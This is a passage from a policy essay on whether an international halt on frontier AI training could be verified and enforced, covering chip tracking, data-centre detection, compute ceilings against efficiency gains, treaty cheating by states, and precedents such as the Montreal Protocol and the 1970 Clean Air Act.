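Nobody in this literature has measured a payoff. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum acknowledge that their numbers convey only an order of preference. That order is enough to identify a stag hunt, but not to calculate whether a player needs to be 40% or 98% sure that its rival will stop before stopping too, and the difference could determine whether either stops in practice. Modellers can show that a conclusion follows from certain assumptions, or that anyone who accepts one conclusion must also accept others, but not that Beijing would stop or whether the risk is 2% or 15%.

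The agreement among the recent papers is also weaker evidence than it may seem. Leonard Dung wrote or co-wrote three of them, and two of the moratorium paper's authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence. These affiliations are a reason to check the papers' premises if Amodei's shares are a reason to check his. The papers do at least state their premises, so readers can check them.

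Most of the models also assume that each side chooses only once. Real developers choose repeatedly, and even in a prisoner's dilemma, repetition can make cooperation worthwhile if each side can see what the other did and respond in kind. This is partly why promises to stop if others do are appealing. But the threat of retaliation won't deter cheating if one round of it gives the cheater a lead that nobody can close. Whether a lead in AI would be decisive therefore affects both the size of the prize and whether there would be a next round in which to retaliate.

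The game also depends on whether the players are states or companies. Most of these papers are about states, while the people who say they cannot stop mostly run companies. A company can lose no more than it is worth, however many people a catastrophe kills. If a company loses 20 instead of 90 in the example's catastrophe, racing against a stopped rival at a risk of 5% is worth 9, and racing against a racing rival at 8% is worth 3.4, against −1 for stopping. At these risks the company is in a prisoner's dilemma, while its country is in a stag hunt, and so is its chief executive as a person who would also die. A chief executive who says "we can't stop" may be describing the company's position correctly, but a government would change that position if it forbade all of its companies to race.

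## Whether a halt could be checked and enforced

Whether rivals in a stag hunt stop depends on how sure each can be that the other has stopped. That depends partly on engineering, which Amodei's January essay addressed briefly by pointing to the lack of an enforcement mechanism.

The most detailed attempt to design an enforceable halt is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which expects superintelligence built with present methods to end in catastrophe. The draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and monitor those above 10²². (FLOP, or floating-point operations, are the arithmetic steps used to train a model.) Training GPT-4 took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, according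 to MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of the draft, so the treaty would forbid companies to repeat runs they finished years ago.

Scher and colleagues think the treaty would be technically sufficient if governments implemented it today, but concede that the political will is missing. Their technical claim depends on control over everything a developer needs: chips, a place to run them, the training run, the finished model, and the research that makes the next model cheaper.

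### Chips and the few companies that make them

Frontier training takes thousands of specialised chips, and very few companies can make them. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) lists the chokepoints. Only ASML makes the lithography machines that print the most advanced chips. TSMC fabricates almost all of those chips and dominates the packaging that joins them to their memory. Three firms (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) make the memory.

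Inspectors could register each AI chip as it leaves the factory and follow it through testing and packaging to a monitored data centre. If inspectors couldn't track a factory's output, governments could close the factory. Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody could secretly build a factory for frontier chips in the next few years, because such factories are too large and complex.

A registry like this needs no new technology, and export controls already use the same chokepoints. But every country with a relevant factory, including China, would have to cooperate, and the registry would miss chips that smugglers diverted in transit.

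It also comes too late for the chips already sold. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the industry, counts 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide and has matched 15.7 million of them to the companies that own them. It attributes 1.12 million of the remaining 4.5 million to China and the rest to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of these too, which would leave about a million chips unaccounted for. Epoch has located far fewer chips than it has matched to owners, only about 15% of the total, although it looked only for large facilities.

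Scher and colleagues insist on locating existing chips even though new ones will soon far outnumber them. The danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips, and a million is a lot even if it is a small share of the total.

Nearly every proposal for checking a halt starts with counting chips, because they are physical objects from a few factories and inspectors can count them. AI's capabilities are harder to measure. Rendall and colleagues, discussing how states judge the balance of power, rightly remark in this sense that AI "escapes easy counting, unlike planes or missiles".

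### Finding a data centre that nobody declared

Researchers measure computing capacity in H100-equivalents, after a widely used Nvidia chip. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts and needs large cooling equipment, which looks odd on a building of only about 2,000 square metres. A site with 1,000 needs cooling units like those on a hospital or supermarket. A site with 100 fits in a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning.

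This is why satellite surveillance works well for large sites but badly for small ones. In one test, a classifier by the researcher Joshua Clymer recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their threshold of 10,000 chips rests on this single analysis, and that intelligence agencies may do better.

Electricity records have a similar limit. A data centre's demand is high and steady day and night, unlike an office's, but so is that of smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines. Inspectors could list the sites that draw 10 megawatts and visit them, but looking for loads of 100 kilowatts would hardly narrow the search, because millions of ordinary businesses use about as much.

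These limits are for an owner who isn't trying to hide. If the owner is, Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out secret sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips, though they think the upper end would be difficult.

How much a secret site matters depends on what it could train. Suppose an H100 performs 10¹⁵ operations a second at its peak, and a training run achieves 40% of that. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the largest training runs at probably more than 10²⁶ FLOP. The time needed would be roughly:

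| Size of secret site | To reach the treaty's ceiling (10²⁴) | To repeat a 10²⁶ run |
|---|---|---|
| 16 H100s | 5 years | 500 years |
| 1,000 | 1 month | 8 years |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 9½ months |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 1 month |

The draft would allow clusters of up to 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored facilities. A site with 1,000 chips could easily exceed that limit undetected, but would need years to match the frontier with present methods. The sites to worry about have tens of thousands of chips. Satellites can spot sites that large unless they are disguised, in which case many people would still know about them.

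### Telling permitted work from forbidden training

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they can take the crude step of turning them off and making sure they stay off. Koopmanschap and Barten treat complete shutdown as the reliable last resort, and the MIRI draft requires it for any facility whose chips inspectors can't verify. Inspectors could therefore already check declared sites for compliance with a rule that no large cluster may run. Hardly anyone proposes such a rule, because the same chips also run existing models for customers, and most people who want a halt would like to keep those models.

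The hard part of checking a halt is letting data-centre chips run while making sure that nobody trains a forbidden model on them. In *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a study led from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Harack, Trager and colleagues judged that states could not verify rules on data-centre computation if they adopted them today, but could after five years of serious effort.

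The study deliberately made the task hard by assuming that developers could spread training over many small sites with little loss, that algorithms would improve fast, and that a treaty would have to cover secret military and intelligence work without exposing it. A halt on large training runs alone would require less, so the study's verdict of "not today" rests on a stricter standard than such a halt would need to meet.

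Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper, describe six ways to check large-scale computing, by which they mean thousands of chips running for months:

| Check | How it would work | What could defeat it | Readiness in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chip | The chip keeps a signed record of the code and data it ran | A state that tampers with the chip or its supply chain | On sale, but too weak against a state |
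| Network taps | Inspectors compare traffic between chips with the declared work | Forbidden work disguised as permitted work | Needs research and new equipment |
| Power sensors and repeated samples | Inspectors rerun parts of the declared work and check that it accounts for all the computing | Code and data built to fool the rerun | Needs research and trusted test clusters |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations in confidence | A small, loyal team | Could start soon |
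| Staff interviews | Inspectors look for inconsistent accounts | Staff who lie well | Could start soon |
| National intelligence | Agencies use informants, hacking and intercepts | Good secrecy; other states may not trust the findings | Already in use |

Inspectors can check a declared training run by rerunning samples of it. During training, the developer saves copies of the model at intervals and deposits a digital fingerprint of each. An inspector picks an interval at random, starts from the saved copy, and repeats the training steps with the declared code and data. If the result doesn't match the next fingerprint, the declaration was false. If 5% of the intervals concealed forbidden work, 60 random checks would have a 95% chance of including at least one of them. A developer could still declare an honest job and run a secret one beside it, so inspectors would also compare the declared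 work with the site's power use.

These checks would expose valuable secrets if inspectors could read the code and data. Harack and colleagues suggest doing the comparison in a neutral data centre that both countries guard. The owner brings the original data, the fingerprints prove that nobody has altered it, and an agreed program reports only whether the work complied with the rules.

The chips' own security features are the closest to ready, and Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, thinks they are good enough for a start. The nonprofit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic have used them in a demonstration in which organisations inspected one another's code and then ran it on private data without revealing the data. Harack says regulators could apply this approach to commercial models at scale today, but he wouldn't rely on it if the United States or China made a determined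 attempt to defeat it.

Baker and colleagues are more pessimistic about the chips. Lone researchers on small budgets have broken leading companies' security features, and Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 in its own and AMD's versions of such technology. Manufacturers usually can't repair a hardware flaw after a chip leaves the factory, so a serious flaw might require replacing millions of chips. The RAND team found a plausible way around every obstacle it identified, but many of the technologies had yet to be built or tested under attack.

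Some of that work has since begun. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes a pilot the company is building, which uses network taps to recompute work on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. It also describes a test site at Lucid Computing, a startup, where a government-funded team attacks verification equipment on racks of H100 servers and publishes both its failures and its successes. This account comes from the builders and gives no test results. The projects show that engineers have moved from papers to hardware, but only on a few racks, which is a much smaller and easier setting than a data centre with 100,000 chips and a hostile owner.

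### Model weights

A finished model consists of its weights, the billions of numbers adjusted during training. They are stored in a file that anyone with access can copy. A chip registry will not reveal that weights have been stolen, and nobody can recall weights that a company has published. Controls on the chips that run models would catch large-scale use of a stolen model but miss small-scale use.

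This gap matters less for a halt on frontier development than it seems, because copying a model doesn't produce a more capable one. Further training could produce one, so the MIRI draft also bans using more than 10²³ FLOP to train an existing model further. The gap would be much more serious if someone had already trained a model that was dangerous to run, because inspectors would then have to police its use as well. Scher and colleagues give this as a reason to stop early.

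A country that stopped alone would also have to guard its model weights. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) points out that the United States might be able to control frontier development through domestic law for a while, if strong export controls and very strong security around weights preserved its lead.

### Better algorithms against a fixed ceiling

The most serious technical objection to a compute ceiling is that researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites published estimates that the computing needed falls by a factor of between three and sixty each year. The Safety Report puts the yearly factor at two to six, based on a 2024 study.

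Suppose that today's most capable model took 10²⁶ FLOP and the ceiling is 10²⁴, a hundred times lower. If efficiency improves by a factor *g* each year, developers could reach the same capability under the ceiling after log(100)/log(*g*) years:

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Research continues freely | Limits on research halve the pace | Limits cut the pace by 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 6.6 years | 13 years | 66 years |
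| 3 times | 4.2 years | 8.4 years | 42 years |
| 6 times | 2.6 years | 5.1 years | 26 years |
| 60 times | 1.1 years | 2.2 years | 11 years |

(Halving the pace means a gain that took one year now takes two.) The result depends less on the starting point. If the largest runs have already reached 10²⁷, the times in the second column become 6.3 years at threefold gains and 1.7 years at sixtyfold.

The halt would not fail on the day these periods ended, because models with that capability already exist. After that, however, someone could pass the frontier without exceeding the ceiling.

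The choice of ceiling also matters. Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed eight proposals for treaties or verification, four of which set a ceiling. One set it at 10²⁵, which would halve every figure in the table, and two set it at 10²⁷, which would allow runs ten times larger than the one assumed here. A fifth proposal, *International Agreements on AI Safety*, would use a threshold to trigger audits and oversight instead of a ban, so it is closer to pacing than to a halt.

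Authorities could lower the ceiling as efficiency improved, and the MIRI draft lets its technical body do so. But they would then have to watch ever smaller clusters. The limit of 16 H100s would reach a single chip in two and a half years if it fell threefold each year, or in eight months if it fell sixtyfold each year. An H100 has only three to ten times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware, so after a few more years, inspectors would have to monitor people's home computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could do this and think it would be wrong to try.

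So much depends on which estimate is right, and the estimates measure slightly different things. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), for example, checks its estimates by looking for models that match an earlier model's capability with less compute than any previous model needed. These could include small models trained on the outputs of large ones. Under a halt there would be no new frontier models to learn from, so some of the efficiency gain would presumably disappear.

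*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) suggests another reason why a ceiling might slow progress in efficiency. It attributes 88% of the efficiency gains it calculates between 2017 and 2023 to two changes whose benefits depend on scale: the move to the transformer, the design behind current language models, and a better balance between model size and training data. If later gains are like these, they will help developers confined to small runs much less. But the calculation relies on extrapolation and covers only the first stage of training, and the techniques behind more recent models may behave differently.

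The average rate can also understate sudden gains. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to nearly two years of progress at the threefold rate. Another discovery of that size could use up much of the margin with little warning.

### Restricting the research itself

The table shows why the MIRI draft restricts research as well as chips. The draft would forbid or supervise research on more efficient general-purpose training, training across scattered sites and better AI chips, while allowing narrow uses such as medical diagnosis. Inspectors would interview researchers and protect whistleblowers. They would also require medium-sized training runs to use approved methods, so an unfamiliar method would be evidence of forbidden research.

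Scher and colleagues think this is practical because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. That argument was stronger in 2025. If AI systems do more of the research, as Amodei says they now do, a small group with plenty of computing power could do work that used to take a large staff, and there would be fewer people to interview or blow the whistle. Restrictions on chips would still help, because those AI systems need chips to run.

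Nobody has measured how much a ban would slow research, and Koopmanschap and Barten leave this for future work. The last two columns of the table therefore show what a ban of a given strength would do, not whether governments could achieve that strength. At threefold gains, even a weak ban would be useful and might add four years. At sixtyfold gains, a ban would have to stop most of the progress to keep the ceiling meaningful for a decade.

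### How a determined government might cheat

A government that wanted to cheat would declare most of its chips and keep back perhaps 10,000 that nobody can trace, rather than build a giant new campus. It could divide the hidden chips among several military buildings, each too small for a satellite analyst to notice, and link them with distributed training. It could start from published model weights and staff the project with people who already do classified work. Each of these steps is plausible, and the other side might discover the project too late.

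Distributed training would weaken any check that relies on finding large buildings, but the Oxford study already assumes that distributed training works. Baker and colleagues say a network of thousands of consumer devices would defeat the checks on chips and their surroundings. They add that such a network would need many accomplices, which gives whistleblowers and intelligence agencies more chances to expose it.

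If each of the six checks had an even chance of exposing the project, and each worked independently, the project would escape them all about one time in 64. That 98% chance of exposure sounds like the 98% assurance that a developer very afraid of defeat needed in the stag hunt example. A chance of exposure is not quite the same as confidence that a rival will comply, but a government that expects exposure has less reason to cheat. The assumption of independence is weak, because a security service that can silence whistleblowers can probably coach interviewees as well. If the six checks are only as effective as two independent ones, the project escapes a quarter of the time.

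Cheating in secret would also be slow. On the earlier assumptions, 10,000 chips would take eight years to complete a run of 10²⁷ FLOP. If efficiency tripled every year, the cheating country could match that capability in two or three years. An open race would reach it in about ten months if compute kept growing fivefold a year and efficiency threefold, as they have recently. So a halt could still delay the next big advance even if one country secretly broke it. But the countries that complied would make no progress while the cheating country advanced, so a government that cares mostly about its relative position may prefer the faster race.

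The MIRI draft is weaker on punishing violations than on detecting them. It would give an accused country five days to respond to an inquiry, after which the coalition's Executive Council could demand more monitoring, take away hardware or call for sanctions. As a last resort, members could carry out limited cyber or military attacks on the facility. These threats might work against a small country. But the council would begin with only the United States and China, and its decisions must be unanimous, including approval of short-notice inspections, so each could block action against itself. Each would be deterred instead by the prospect that the other would resume racing, as in the repeated games of the previous section, and by the risk that the other's intelligence services would uncover a violation.

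A country could also break the agreement openly. The draft requires twelve months' notice of withdrawal, and the other countries could use that year to make sure the departing country didn't keep the means to build superintelligence. But a country leaving in order to race would be unlikely to wait. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that leaving existing chips in use shortens the time a defector would need to build superintelligence. Destroying the chips and dismantling the supply chain could lengthen that time to a decade or more, but everyone would lose the use of current AI.

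Even if everyone obeyed a halt, chips could accumulate while nobody was allowed to use them for frontier training, and developers could then make one enormous leap when the restriction ended. This problem is known as hardware overhang. If compute kept growing fivefold a year through a two-year halt, the first run afterwards could be 25 times larger than the last one before it. If efficiency also tripled each year, that run would be equivalent to one 225 times larger. These figures are probably too high, because companies would have less reason to buy chips during a halt. Authorities could also raise the compute ceiling in stages, and two of the eight proposals in Koopmanschap and Barten's review would cap chip production. Overhang is therefore an argument against ending a halt abruptly, and against starting one that is likely to collapse, because nobody could then manage the stages.

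### Impossible, unbuilt or unfunded

Some enforcement tasks look impossible with any method now in view. Nobody can recall a published model or reliably spot a 100-chip installation from the air, and chip controls would be of little use if a home computer could ever train a dangerous model. A halt doesn't yet require recalling models, finding installations that small or policing home computers, but with sixtyfold gains in efficiency and unrestricted research, it might require some of this within a few years.

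The checks on what chips are doing still need engineering work, which the people working on them expect to take years rather than decades. Factory monitoring, inspections, interviews and whistleblower programmes depend much more on governments agreeing than on engineering. Amodei dismissed enforcement in January 2026, six months after the Oxford study was published with its five-year estimate. By then, Anthropic had already taken part in the OpenMined demonstration.

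Five years is a long time if dangerous systems are only one or two years away, as Amodei believed in January. A developer with that view could reasonably say that verification will arrive too late, but that objection is about when the work started and how much funding it received. Baker and colleagues found that, as of early 2025, the specific problems on their list mostly received little or no work. They name two exceptions. One type of tamper-resistant hardware received $4.1 million in grants in 2024, enough to buy about 130 H100 chips at the price the MIRI draft gives for sixteen. A further $2 million to $10 million was expected in 2025 for a wider group of hardware mechanisms, not all of them for verification.

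Philanthropic funders announced both sums, so the figures don't measure what the developers have spent. According to Amodo, leading figures from all the major developers asked the American government on 28 July 2026 to support work on tools for pacing AI development. A developer that says it can't stop because nobody could enforce an agreement could make that claim more credible by publishing its verification budget alongside its training budget.

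## What past technologies and industries show

Amodei doubts that governments would ever give up something as valuable as AI. One way to check this is to look at valuable technologies that people have held back before. Past industries have also told lawmakers that a restriction was impossible or ruinous, and some of them then had to comply with it.

### Four technologies that people held back

| Case | What people gave up | Who had to hold back | How anyone could check | Who broke ranks | How long it held |
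|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | Some months of research in a new field | A small group of specialists | Colleagues and journals | Nobody, as far as is known | Seven months, then safety rules |
| Biological weapons | A weapon of doubtful use to nuclear powers | Nearly every state | No inspections | The Soviet Union, Iraq | Since 1975, with major cheating until about 1992 |
| Human cloning and germline editing | Some fertility treatment, perhaps inherited advantages | Clinics and laboratories everywhere | Licences, and the difficulty of hiding a child | He Jiankui in 2018 | Cloning since 1997; editing with one known breach |
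| Ozone-depleting chemicals | Cheap, safe, profitable products | A few dozen producers, nearly every state | Production reports and air samples | Smugglers, some Chinese factories | Since 1989 |

In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking biologists everywhere to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, meaning DNA spliced together from different organisms. They worried about experiments that would give bacteria new toxins or antibiotic resistance, or put genes from tumour viruses into bacteria that can live in the human gut. The following February, about 140 people met at Asilomar in California and replaced the moratorium with safety rules that were stricter for experiments judged more dangerous.

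The recombinant DNA moratorium delayed the field by seven months. Nobody had a product to sell yet, and the researchers who had to stop understood the experiments better than anyone and expected to resume them. Commercial pressure had grown by 1977, when a University of California team racing to clone the insulin gene used a piece of bacterial DNA that the National Institutes of Health had not yet certified, though the team said it destroyed the results and began again. One breach is weak evidence, but it is consistent with Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research*, which cites Asilomar as a success but adds that commercial rivals hold back much less readily than scientific ones.

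The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, forbids states to develop, make or stockpile biological weapons. It has no inspectors. A state that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. President Nixon had ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969, partly because a country with nuclear weapons had little military use for them. The Soviet Union joined the treaty and then expanded its programme, much of it inside a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat that came to employ tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax from a military plant in Sverdlovsk killed at least 66 people, and Soviet officials blamed bad meat. Western governments suspected violations but badly underestimated the programme until one of its senior scientists, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. Boris Yeltsin admitted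 its existence in 1992.

Of the four cases, this one gives Amodei's argument the most support. An authoritarian state signed a ban, broke it for about seventeen years, and kept a very large workforce quiet for most of that time, which should make us less confident that whistleblowers would expose secret AI projects. The United States did not restart its own programme in response, but it thought it was losing little by abstaining. A government that expected AI to decide the balance of power would think it had much more to lose.

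Nobody has verifiably cloned a human, although scientists in Scotland announced the cloning of Dolly the sheep in 1997. No binding global treaty prohibits human cloning. Dozens of countries ban it, but the United States has no federal ban, and a 2005 UN declaration on cloning has no legal force. A similar mixture of laws, licences and professional disgrace discourages germline editing, which changes an embryo's genes in ways its descendants would inherit. He Jiankui, a scientist in China, announced in 2018 that twin girls had been born from embryos he had edited, and a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison.

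The known defector was in China, and the Chinese state punished him. This is weak evidence against the idea that Beijing will always do whatever others forgo, because the state had little to gain. Dolly was the only lamb from 277 attempts, few people want a cloned child, and a country that edited embryos hoping for more intelligent citizens would wait twenty years to see any advantage.

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were already profitable when governments restricted them. Companies sold them for refrigerators, car air conditioning, aerosols and cleaning electronics. In the mid-1970s the chemical company DuPont had more than half of American production capacity and nearly a quarter of the world's. Because CFCs damage the ozone layer, the Montreal Protocol of 1987 committed countries to halve production over about ten years. Governments soon tightened this to a full phase-out by 1996 in rich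 countries and 2010 in poorer ones, which received money to help them comply. Members also restricted trade in CFCs with countries outside the treaty, which made staying out costly, and eventually every member of the United Nations joined.

Countries report how much they produce of each ozone-depleting chemical, and scientists can check the totals by sampling the air. After 2012, monitoring stations detected more CFC-11 than the reports could explain. Researchers traced much of the excess to eastern China, and emissions fell again within a few years. A banned AI training run would not release anything that distant stations could sample in this way.

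The Montreal Protocol is the best precedent for a coordinated and lasting end to a profitable activity, but substitutes made it far easier. People kept their refrigerators, and the big producers sold the replacement chemicals. A more capable AI model has no substitute, unless existing models are good enough to count as one.

### Is restraint more common than it looks?

Katja Grace, lead researcher at AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, thinks that restraint in developing technology is common. *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) lists valuable technologies that people have slowed or avoided because of worries about safety or ethics, including nuclear power, fracking, geoengineering, gene drives, human cloning and much medical research. From the 1970s to the 2000s, for example, American regulators forbade human trials of vaccines against strep A, a bacterium that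 killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide.

She infers that economic forces are weaker than people suppose. Useful technology often sits unused even when nobody is trying to slow it down. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939.

Her list mixes technologies that nearly everyone avoided with ones that only some countries avoided. France banned fracking while the United States built an industry on it, and several countries gave up nuclear power while others kept building reactors. The replacement argument predicts this pattern, in which some abstain and others carry on. The informative cases for a halt on frontier AI are those in which nearly everyone abstained, such as cloning, and there are far fewer of them.

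Grace also makes an argument that doesn't depend on history. If a kind of AI would probably destroy whoever built it, no one has an economic incentive to build it, just as the world needs no treaty to stop people eating sand. In this version of the race, stopping is the best choice whatever the rival does. The argument works only if developers recognise the danger, and Grace accepts that they may be committed to a mistake about it. She also suspects that people wrongly treat a delay as worthless because it can't last for ever, or a rule as worthless because it can't stop every project. Amodei's claim that stopping is "untenable" has some of the same problem.

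Matthijs Maas, who studies AI governance and law, has collected more cases of technological restraint than anyone else. He listed about 160 candidates, many of which needed further analysis. *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) describes some of them. States abandoned most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes they began or considered. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union gave up radiological "death dust", and nobody built the 10-gigaton bomb that the physicist Edward Teller planned.

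Maas thinks restraint looks rarer than it is because people remember the weapons that states built better than the ones they declined to build, and because they tend to assume afterwards that an abandoned technology could never have worked. He acknowledges that motives were mixed. Some programmes ended because of cost or bureaucratic infighting, and concern about risk, treaties or public opinion seems to have been decisive in only a few. Some of his examples are also doubtful. He attributes the decline of early electric cars to buyers who found petrol engines more masculine, but poor batteries probably mattered more. *The History, Epistemology and Strategy of Technological Restraint*, another version of the essay, describes the project as in progress and says that he does not yet think restraint is warranted for AI.

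Whether nuclear restraint counts as a success also depends on how many exceptions are tolerable. Most states that could build a bomb haven't, which is impressive, but nine states have one. If a single superintelligence could cause a catastrophe, a halt with nine exceptions would be close to useless.

### More profitable, more general, easier to copy

People who doubt that these precedents apply to AI say it is more profitable, more general and easier to copy than any technology on the lists. Maas accepts much of this. He observes that states and companies found it easier to give up technologies that took a long time to build and earned nothing along the way, that belonged to a single institution, or that the public disliked. AI has these features weakly or not at all. For example, each model earns money while its developers build the next.

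Profit is probably the strongest part of the objection, since none of the four technologies in the table offered anyone as much money as Amodei expects from AI. AI's generality matters too. Diplomats can list forbidden chemicals one by one, but a halt on frontier training gives up better medicine, software and weapons all at once. These losses make a halt less attractive without making it harder to check, since inspectors look for large training runs regardless of the model's purpose.

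In the 1990s the American government tried to restrict strong encryption, partly by controlling exports. Code crossed borders anyway, and by 2000 the government had largely given up. A published AI model can be copied much like that code, but training a new frontier model still takes scarce chips. In this respect frontier developers look more like the CFC producers, who were few and needed large plants.

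### Carmakers and the 1975 deadline

On 17 September 1970 Edward Cole, the president of General Motors, wrote to Senator Edmund Muskie about a bill that would make 1975 cars emit 90% less pollution than 1970 cars. In the letter, which the Congressional Record's *National Air Quality Standards Act of 1970* prints in full, Cole said this "simply is not technologically possible within the time frame required". He explained that GM's experimental cars already had very low emissions in the laboratory, but that mass-produced cars would have to match them for 50,000 miles in the hands of ordinary drivers, which he compared to manufacturing moon rockets by the million. Five days later the Senate passed the bill by 73 votes to 0, according to the Congressional Record. Congress knew the technology wasn't ready, as Live Science's *California declared war on smog in the 1970s* points out, and meant the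 law to bring it about.

Ford's warning was more dramatic. Autocar quotes the company as saying that "some of the changes in this bill" could prevent it from making cars after 1 January 1975. The Cry Wolf Project, a campaign site that collects failed industry predictions, leaves out those words in *Clean Air Act of 1970*, so Ford seems to be condemning the whole law. The site also quotes the carmakers' trade association as saying that manufacturers would have to shut down.

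Carmakers did not shut down. From the 1975 model year, they fitted most American cars with catalytic converters, which turn exhaust gases into less harmful ones. Environmental Protection's *Converting the masses* (1999) reports that by 1999 cars were 97% cleaner than in 1970.

But the industry never had to meet the original deadline. In 1973 William Ruckelshaus, head of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), allowed an extra year and set weaker interim limits. Time reported that the campaigner Ralph Nader called this a capitulation, while GM's chairman was dismayed that even the interim limits were so strict. According to a newspaper column in the Congressional Record, the three big carmakers then pleaded for another delay. Congress gave them more time. The original limits on hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide took full effect in 1980 and 1981, and the limit on nitrogen oxides did so only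 in the 1990s.

Cole's careful claim about the date was nearly right for GM, but the predictions of a shutdown were wrong. When Cole said "not technologically possible," it turned out to mean only that GM didn't know how to meet the limits. In EPA tests in late 1972, Honda's new engine met the 1975 limits for hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide without a converter. Honda then modified a large Chevrolet, which also passed.

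GM may have been partly to blame for the lack of pollution-control technology. The Pop History Dig says the Justice Department sued the four big carmakers and their trade association for conspiring from 1953 to 1969 to hold back pollution controls. The companies settled without admitting anything. If the allegation was true, the companies telling Congress that the technology did not exist had agreed not to develop it.

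### How CFC makers changed their minds

DuPont at first disputed the science of ozone depletion. In 1975 its chairman called the theory "a science fiction tale", according to *Du Pont*, a hostile history by Greenpeace. The same history says the company helped found a lobby group against regulation in 1980 and suspended its research into alternatives to CFCs once Ronald Reagan took office. DuPont says it played an active part in solving the problem, and points to the National Medal of Technology it received in 2002. Both accounts can be broadly true, because the company changed sides. In March 1988 it announced it would stop making CFCs. The same month, the Los Angeles Times' *Phase-Out of CFCs Poses Challenge to Chemical Industry* reported that the carmakers' association could tolerate an "orderly" phase-out that left time to develop alternatives.

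The scientific evidence had grown much stronger by then, but DuPont's interests had changed too. It owned patents on several promising substitutes, and a ban on CFCs would create a market for them. When evidence and interests change together, it is hard to tell from a company's reversal which one caused it.

The economists Eban Goodstein and Hart Hodges reported in The American Prospect in 1997 that industry found replacements for some CFCs in as little as two years, rather than the eight or nine that had been forecast. The telecommunications company Nortel spent $1 million replacing CFCs as a cleaning agent and saved $4 million. Carmakers forecast in 1993 that the CFC rules would add $650 to $1,200 to the price of a car, but the actual increase was between $40 and $400.

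The CFC phase-out was still expensive overall, and forecasts of its cost varied widely. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *The High Cost Of Cool* predicted costs of $44.5 billion to $99.4 billion over a decade for American refrigeration and air conditioning alone. The National Academies' *Policy Implications of Greenhouse Warming* (1992) put the cost of the whole American phase-out at about $2 billion a year, less than half the yearly average of the think tank's lowest estimate. A DuPont employee looking back in *An industry perspective of the CFC phaseout* called the economic costs high.

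### Forecast costs and actual costs

Goodstein and Hodges gathered a dozen forecasts of what it would cost to reduce pollution or workplace hazards. All of them were too high, and all but one were at least double the actual cost. They found the opposite for cleaning up pollution that already existed. Some of their examples are:

| Rule | Forecast | Later figure |
|---|---|---|
| Vinyl chloride in factories (1974) | $109 million a year for a loose limit; strict limit unattainable | About $20 million a year for the strict limit |
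| Sulphur dioxide from power stations (1990) | $1,500 a ton (industry), $750 (EPA) | Permits at about $100 a ton in 1997 |
| Halving, then ending, CFC production | $3.55 a kilogram for half (1988) | $2.45 a kilogram for all of it (1993) |
| Sewage treatment (1972) | $12.6 billion | More than $160 billion by 1981 |

The closest past case to an outright claim of impossibility involves vinyl chloride, an ingredient of PVC plastic. A consultant to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) said that factories could not reduce the gas to one part per million, and the president of Firestone's plastics division predicted economic disaster. OSHA imposed the limit anyway, factories met it, and PVC prices rose by about 6%.

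The dozen examples all point the same way, which raises the question of how they were chosen. Some rely on industry forecasts, which companies have a reason to inflate, and the CFC row compares one forecast with another. *On the accuracy of regulatory cost estimates* (Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson, 2000) takes a more careful approach, comparing regulators' own forecasts with later studies of 28 rules. The forecast of total cost was too high for 14 rules and too low for three.

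Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson (1999) describe the method in an earlier version, which covered 25 rules. They consulted more than 50 experts and looked for every rule that had both an agency forecast and a detailed study of what happened. They counted a forecast as accurate if the actual cost fell within the forecast's own margin of error, or within 25% of a forecast given as a single figure.

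Harrington and his colleagues found that EPA and OSHA forecasts of the cost per unit of pollution removed were often accurate, and were too low about as often as they were too high. Total costs came in below forecast partly because the rules removed less pollution than regulators had expected. For example, Goodstein and Hodges list OSHA's 1976 coke oven rule among the great overestimates, with a forecast more than five times the actual cost, but Harrington and his colleagues found that the steel industry spent less mainly because many plants didn't fully comply. A halt on AI could also appear to cost less than forecast if developers didn't fully comply.

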